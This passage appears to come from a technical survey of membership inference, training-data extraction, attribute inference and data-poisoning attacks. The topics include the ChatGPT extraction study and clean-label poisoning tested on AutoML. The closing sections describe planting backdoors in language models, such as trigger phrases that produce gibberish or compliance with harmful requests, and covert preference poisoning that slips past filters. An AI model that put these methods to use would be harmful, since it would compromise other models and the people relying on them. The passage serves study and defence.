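Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well the full test works on pre-training data in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models from scratch, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of texts from C4, so every text was in the training data of about half the models. The largest pool held about 100 million texts.

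They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. With 128 reference models, and targets that went through their data once, the results were:

| Parameters of the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
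| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The LiRA attack always did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models wouldn't have helped much, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. An attacker with few reference models may do better with RMIA, a test that also compares the record with other texts. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, but with 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 compared with 0.658 for RMIA.

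The AUC is also a poor measure of accuracy on the most confident guesses, which matter most to an attacker. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Since the pool had about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, this is a true-positive rate of only about 0.01% at a false-positive rate of about 0.004%. Whether the attack recognised a given member also often depended on which target the team attacked and on the order in which that target had seen its data.

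Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large models. Hayes's team point out that these studies used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer material.

Training on the same data more than once makes membership inference much easier. When a 140-million-parameter model was trained on only about 524,000 texts, the attack's AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. Fine-tuning often means several passes through a small data set, so a company's private fine-tuning data may be at greater risk than the base model's pre-training data. Hayes and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they trained their models from scratch.

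They also found that membership inference and extraction don't necessarily succeed on the same texts. They couldn't extract any of the 713 correctly identified members with a meaningful probability. Even for the easiest one, an attacker who already had its first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. GPT-2 was trained on its data for about 12 passes, which may be one reason extraction worked so much better on it.

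### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted over 10,000 different memorised texts from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, with $200 worth of queries and no proxy model. Because OpenAI's training data was secret, they checked the results by searching for the model's output in nine terabytes of public text, and counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical.

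This check misses training texts that aren't in the collection. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found memorised text in 150, compared with 70 using the collection. They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them.

An attacker without such a collection could use zlib as a reference, as in the GPT-2 attack. Of the outputs that this comparison selected from the same sample of 494, more than 30% contained text that the team could find online. The comparison requires token probabilities, which OpenAI didn't return for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the extraction and the check against public text work without them.

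The chat model had looked safe in ordinary tests. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the beginnings of texts they had already extracted from it, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. Training the model as an assistant had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it, so a company that tests only the finished assistant can badly underestimate the risk. The team told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing. Their attack was specific to this model and, as far as they knew, didn't work on any other commercial model they had tested.

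### Inferring private attributes through a copied service

An attacker who has copied a service can also search the copy for private information. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) copied BERT services for Trustpilot reviews, news stories and blog posts. These services were very similar to those that He's team had attacked with misspelled texts.

The attacker then runs some texts whose writers' age and gender are known through the copy, collects the internal representations, and trains a small network to predict age or gender from these representations. To infer the age or gender of a writer in the service's training data, the attacker runs that writer's text through the copy and then the small network. For news, the attacker instead infers which of five people a story mentions. The table shows accuracy for reviews and blogs. For news it shows an F1 score,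 which combines the share of names the attack found with the share of its guesses that were right.

| Method | News: names | Blogs: age and gender | Trustpilot: age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 50.1 | 50.4% | 61.9% |
| Representations from unmodified BERT | 30.6 | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Representations from the copy | 84.2 | 65.7% | 64.0% |

Chen's team conclude that the copy makes private information much easier to infer. On Trustpilot, however, the copy beat the constant guess by only 2.2 points, and that advantage disappeared when the service used XLNet and the copy used BERT. Unmodified BERT did 11 points worse than the constant guess, which suggests that the small network trained on its representations was poorly trained. The large gap between BERT and the copy on Trustpilot is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

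It is also unclear whether the information came from the service's training data. People's writing gives clues to their age and gender whether or not a model trained on it. The researchers tested the attack only on texts from the training data, so they can't show that it works better on those than on other people's texts. When they copied the services using the training texts themselves as queries, the attack did slightly worse on all three tasks than in the table, which suggests that it doesn't work better on training texts. The experiment is stronger evidence that a copy can help to profile a writer than that it reveals what the service learned about that person.

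### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorise texts that they see many times, so developers often remove duplicates from the training data. This takes some computation but is unlikely to harm the model much. The forms of deduplication that researchers have tested seem to give little protection. When Hayes and colleagues removed texts with the same opening from C4, the dataset shrank by 3.9% and the AUC of their attack fell only from 0.683 to 0.680.

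Nasr's team compared versions of the public Pythia models trained with and without duplicate data. They generated a billion tokens from each version and used them to estimate how many different 50-token sequences an attacker could extract in total. Removing duplicates reduced the estimate by 5% for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and by almost nothing for the one with 6.9 billion. However, the share of output that was memorised rose from 0.453% to 0.578% for the smaller model and from 0.548% to 0.596% for the larger one.

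Removing duplicates doesn't always prevent memorisation, partly because the usual methods compare whole documents. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but the web links that GPT-2 memorised occurred dozens of times within a single document. Comparing shorter passages could remove such repeats, but it wouldn't protect a record that occurs only once.

### Differential privacy

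Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training method that uses randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the perturbation budget of an adversarial example, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual method limits the size of each record's gradient during training and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients.

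Under this definition, the true-positive rate of a membership-inference attack can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members, however many reference models the attacker trains. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the limit at that false-positive rate is above 100% and therefore useless. A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also states ε.

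Carlini and colleagues, in their GPT-2 study, list the drawbacks of differentially private training. Training takes longer, and the model is usually less accurate because it can't learn much from rare examples. It is also hard to decide what counts as one record. If a person's phone number appears on five web pages, protecting each page separately gives that person much weaker protection. Treating everything about one person as a single record would solve this, but text collected from the web isn't labelled by the person it concerns.

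A company that fine-tunes a public model is in a better position to protect its training data. It often knows which customer or patient each record belongs to, and it can add noise only during fine-tuning, so the model keeps the general abilities it learned from public data. The noise protects the company's own records but not the base model's pre-training data.

### Withholding scores

LiRA and EZ-MIA both need the probabilities that the target assigns to particular labels or tokens. A service can block them in this form by returning only labels or text, but customers who use the probabilities then lose them too. Withholding probabilities also doesn't stop a model from writing out memorised text, as the extraction from ChatGPT showed.

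Returning only labels also did little against attribute inference. When Chen and colleagues restricted their BERT services in this way, the attack's score fell from 84.2 to 77.5 on news and by less than a point on the other two tasks. Adding noise to the scores was counterproductive. The strongest noise cut the news service's accuracy from 80.0% to 65.1%, while the attack's score rose to 88.3.

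## Poisoned training data designed on a proxy and tested on Google Cloud AutoML

Google Cloud AutoML trains an image classifier on photographs that a customer uploads. Customers often collect them from the web or from their own users, so attackers can slip in altered ones. The attacker picks one image for the trained classifier to mislabel, such as a particular photograph of a bird that they want labelled "dog". They then make small changes to some photographs of dogs and leave them where the customer will find them. The altered photographs still look like dogs and are labelled "dog", so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. The attacker doesn't alter the bird photograph or add it to the training data.

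The attacker can't try out the poisoned images on the customer's classifier, because the customer trains it only after collecting them. They need a proxy to predict what training on the images will do. In formal terms, they look for changes Δ to the poisoned images that minimise

L(x, y′; θ(Δ))

where L is the loss, x is the chosen image, y′ is the wanted label, and θ(Δ) stands for the weights that the customer's training will produce from the poisoned data. Calculating exactly how θ depends on Δ would mean tracing every step of the training, which isn't feasible for a deep network. The published attacks therefore approximate it.

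### One altered photograph against a frozen public model

The problem is much easier if the customer freezes every layer of a public model except the last, because the attacker can then download most of the future classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, altered a training image b into a poisoned image p by minimising

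‖f(p) − f(x)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where f gives an image's internal representation just before the last layer, and β controls how closely p must resemble b. Training shifts the boundary between the classes until p is on the side of its correct label. The chosen image has nearly the same representation, so it ends up on that side too.

Shafahi's team tested the attack on a classifier that told dogs from fish, built on the public model InceptionV3 with 1,800 photographs. Adding a single poisoned photograph worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target image, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The team warn that a 100% success rate isn't typical. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

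The attack was much harder when training changed every layer, even though the network still started from pre-trained weights. The early layers adjusted so that the poisoned image's representation moved back among those of its own class, while the chosen image's stayed where it was. The attack needed about 50 poisoned images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the chosen image, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

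### Proxies at different stages of training

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) attacks classifiers trained from random weights. The method trains a proxy for two steps on data that includes the poisoned images, measures the loss for the attacker's chosen label, and calculates which pixel changes would have lowered it. Poisons designed on one proxy overfitted to its weights at that moment. The method therefore uses 24 proxies, each at a different stage of training, and restarts a proxy from new random weights whenever it reaches the last stage.

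When the victim trained a network from scratch and 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Matching representations, as Shafahi's team had done, never worked in this setting. When the victim instead fine-tuned a network whose starting weights the attacker knew, about 25 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed every time. Training from scratch therefore gives some protection.

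### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper method that needs only one trained proxy. If the attacker could put the chosen image into the training data with the wanted label, each training step on it would move the weights against a gradient a. The poisoned images have to produce a similar gradient while keeping their correct labels. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the proxy's loss on poisoned image i with respect to the weights. The attacker keeps the proxy's weights fixed and changes the pixels to minimise

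1 − cos(a, Σᵢ gᵢ)

Suppose the proxy has only two weights and a = (1, 0). Two poisoned images with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −0.2) have the average gradient (1, 0.4), whose cosine with a is 1/√(1² + 0.4²), or 0.93. The second image partly cancels the first one's sideways push. A training step of size 0.1 on this average lowers the loss for the wanted label by about 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.1, as much as a step along a itself would. (Defenders who alter a service's outputs to misdirect a copy rely on the same principle.)

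Any positive cosine lowers that loss, provided the steps are small enough. Geiping's team prove that if the cosine stays above some positive value throughout training, the loss for the attacker's chosen label keeps falling until it levels off. But the attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights, and the match may not carry over to the weights the victim's model passes through during training. It did carry over in one test, where the average cosine stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network but turned negative after the first phase in a clean one.

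Since one proxy is enough, the attacker can download a public ImageNet classifier instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics card, and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

### Results on Google Cloud AutoML

Both teams then tested their poisons on Google's service. They uploaded the poisoned data themselves, so they attacked no real customer.

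| | MetaPoison | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Proxies | 24 ResNet20 networks that the team trained | One public ResNet-18 |
| Share of data poisoned | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Largest change to a pixel value | 8/255, plus a slight colour shift | 32/255 |
| Classifiers trained by AutoML | 20, for 10 photographs of birds | 5, for one photograph of an otter |
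| Wanted label came first | Over 15% | 1 of 5 |

In the ImageNet test, the target label, "Labrador retriever", was also among the top five labels in all five runs, so the poison had an effect each time. But a customer who uses only the top label would have seen an error in one of the five runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be much higher or lower.

The 0.1% budget was also large enough to cover roughly every photograph of a Labrador in the training data, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size and all the poisoned images came from the Labrador class. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker altered 250 photographs, which was 0.5% of the data and one in twenty of the dogs. That seems more realistic for an outsider.

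The public ResNet-18 was also trained on ImageNet, the dataset that the team uploaded. This overlap may not matter much, because the attack still succeeded in four of five laboratory runs when the researchers trained the proxy on a random half of ImageNet and the victim on another.

Google doesn't disclose how AutoML trains its models or which architecture it uses. The tests therefore can't show whether the service starts from random or pre-trained weights, although the laboratory results suggest that the choice makes a large difference.

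### How success rates depend on the test

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that published success rates depend too heavily on the test setting to be compared. Tom Goldstein co-authored this paper as well as *Poison Frogs*, *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*, so the criticism comes partly from the researchers who developed the attacks.

The attack from *Poison Frogs* succeeded 92% of the time when reproduced in a setting close to one of the paper's own. When the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly cropped and flipped the images, success fell to 51%. When the only change was to mirror the chosen image after designing the poisons, it fell to 7%. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a real object can't know the exact image in advance, so this is a serious limitation.

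They also found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. With the percentage fixed at 1%, success rates changed with the size of the data set, but in no consistent direction.

Schwarzschild's team then ran the attacks under identical conditions, with 1% of the data poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 8/255. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack for cases where the attacker doesn't know the victim's model. The attack surrounds the chosen image's representation with those of several poisoned images. The bullseye polytope attack is a later variant.

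| Attack | Frozen layers, known to the attacker | Frozen layers, unknown to the attacker | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one representation (*Poison Frogs*) | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | – | – | 26.0% |

The best attack on frozen layers was 90% less successful when the attacker had the wrong pre-trained model. Keeping the base model secret therefore also helps against poisoning, as long as attackers can't identify it.

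The success of gradient matching also depends on the proxy. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark with a ResNet-18 as proxy, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against another ResNet-18 but only 8% against VGG11. Using six proxies of three architectures, including VGG11, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

Some images are also much easier to attack than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to make a model misclassify 100 photographs of aeroplanes as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. It always succeeded for 58.67% of the combinations of photograph and class, but succeeded less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data, and Xu's team note that success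 drops severely for attackers who have only a proxy.

The easiest images to attack were generally those that clean networks often misclassified during training. A company can therefore train several networks on data it trusts to find which important images are vulnerable, then check the classifier's answers on those images more carefully.

### Defences for image classifiers

The 2026 survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* divides defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that limit the examples' effect during training, and those that examine the finished model. Geiping's team tested some defences of the first two kinds.

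To test filtering, they poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in one class and removed the 500 whose representations in the network were most unusual. On average, 248 of these were poisoned, whereas random removal would have caught 200. The filter also removed 252 clean images and left about 1,750 poisoned ones. It performed poorly because the poisoned images' representations were spread out like those of clean images.

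Randomly cropping and flipping the training images is a defence that adds almost no work, because most developers already do it to improve accuracy. It cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. But the rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same cropping and flipping while designing the poisoned images, so the defence works mainly against attackers who don't expect it.

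The researchers also tried defending the classifier with the gradient noise used in differential privacy. Enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15% also reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 20 points. An attacker who knew the amount of noise could make the poisons more effective against this defence by adding the same amount while designing them.

Discarding data at random doesn't help much either. In tests on ImageNet, the attack still succeeded in all five runs when the victim trained on half of the poisoned data set, and in three of five when it trained on 30%.

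Huang and colleagues recommend that no single source supply a large share of the training set or of any one class. This would have ruled out the ImageNet test on AutoML, in which one attacker altered nearly a whole class. The limit is harder to enforce when attackers can post their images under many names.

### Triggers that need no proxy

Attackers who can also alter the input to the finished model may not need a proxy. In a backdoor attack, they teach the model to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in an image or a phrase in a prompt. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor for image classifiers that uses a fixed pattern and requires no proxy training. That would be a considerable advance if the attack also works in other tests, because neither of the clean-label backdoors in Schwarzschild's benchmark ever succeeded more than 10% of the time.

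Backdoors are simpler to plant in a language model when nobody checks the text, because the poisoned documents can openly demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough for any of them.

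The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so a developer can't count on a huge data set to dilute the poison. Souly's team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to make it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

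These results don't yet amount to a complete attack on a commercial assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive developers' later safety training. Gibberish output is also fairly harmless, and a filter could probably find documents full of gibberish.

### Poisoned text that filters miss

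Two studies from 2026 suggest that filters do much worse when the poisoned text looks normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attacker who contributes examples to a crowdsourced fine-tuning set to extract proprietary data. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones about mathematics and had three anomaly detectors flag the most unusual 2%. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, meaning it missed most of the poisoned examples and many of those it flagged were honest.

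Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used Google's Gemma-3, a public model, to write poisoned training data. They told it to feel positive about a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer in which a list of search patterns or another language model found a hint of the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one explained an API as "A software intermediary". Models fine-tuned on these answers still began to name the subject when asked for their favourite country, person or religion.

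Gemma-3 isn't quite a proxy here, because the attacker computes nothing on it that depends on the model under attack. But the poison did carry over to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though the strength of its effect varied widely. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, his name appeared in 96% of Qwen3-14B's answers but only 6% of those from Gemma-4-12B, a newer relative of the model used to generate the poison. Without the poison, his name never appeared in either model's answers.

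Unlike in Souly's results, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This is probably because clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to counteract the backdoor, whereas every clean example counteracts a general preference. Most of the tests used only poisoned data. The attack is therefore a realistic threat from someone who supplies a whole data set, but much less so from one contributor among many.

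None of the 11 defences that Draganov's team applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. In one, the team told a language model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. The team also trained a classifier on known poison, but it identified the type of example correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five types.

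Examining the finished model worked better. Direct questions and automated interviews sometimes revealed the planted preference, but less often when it appeared only after a password. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with records of where the training data came from.
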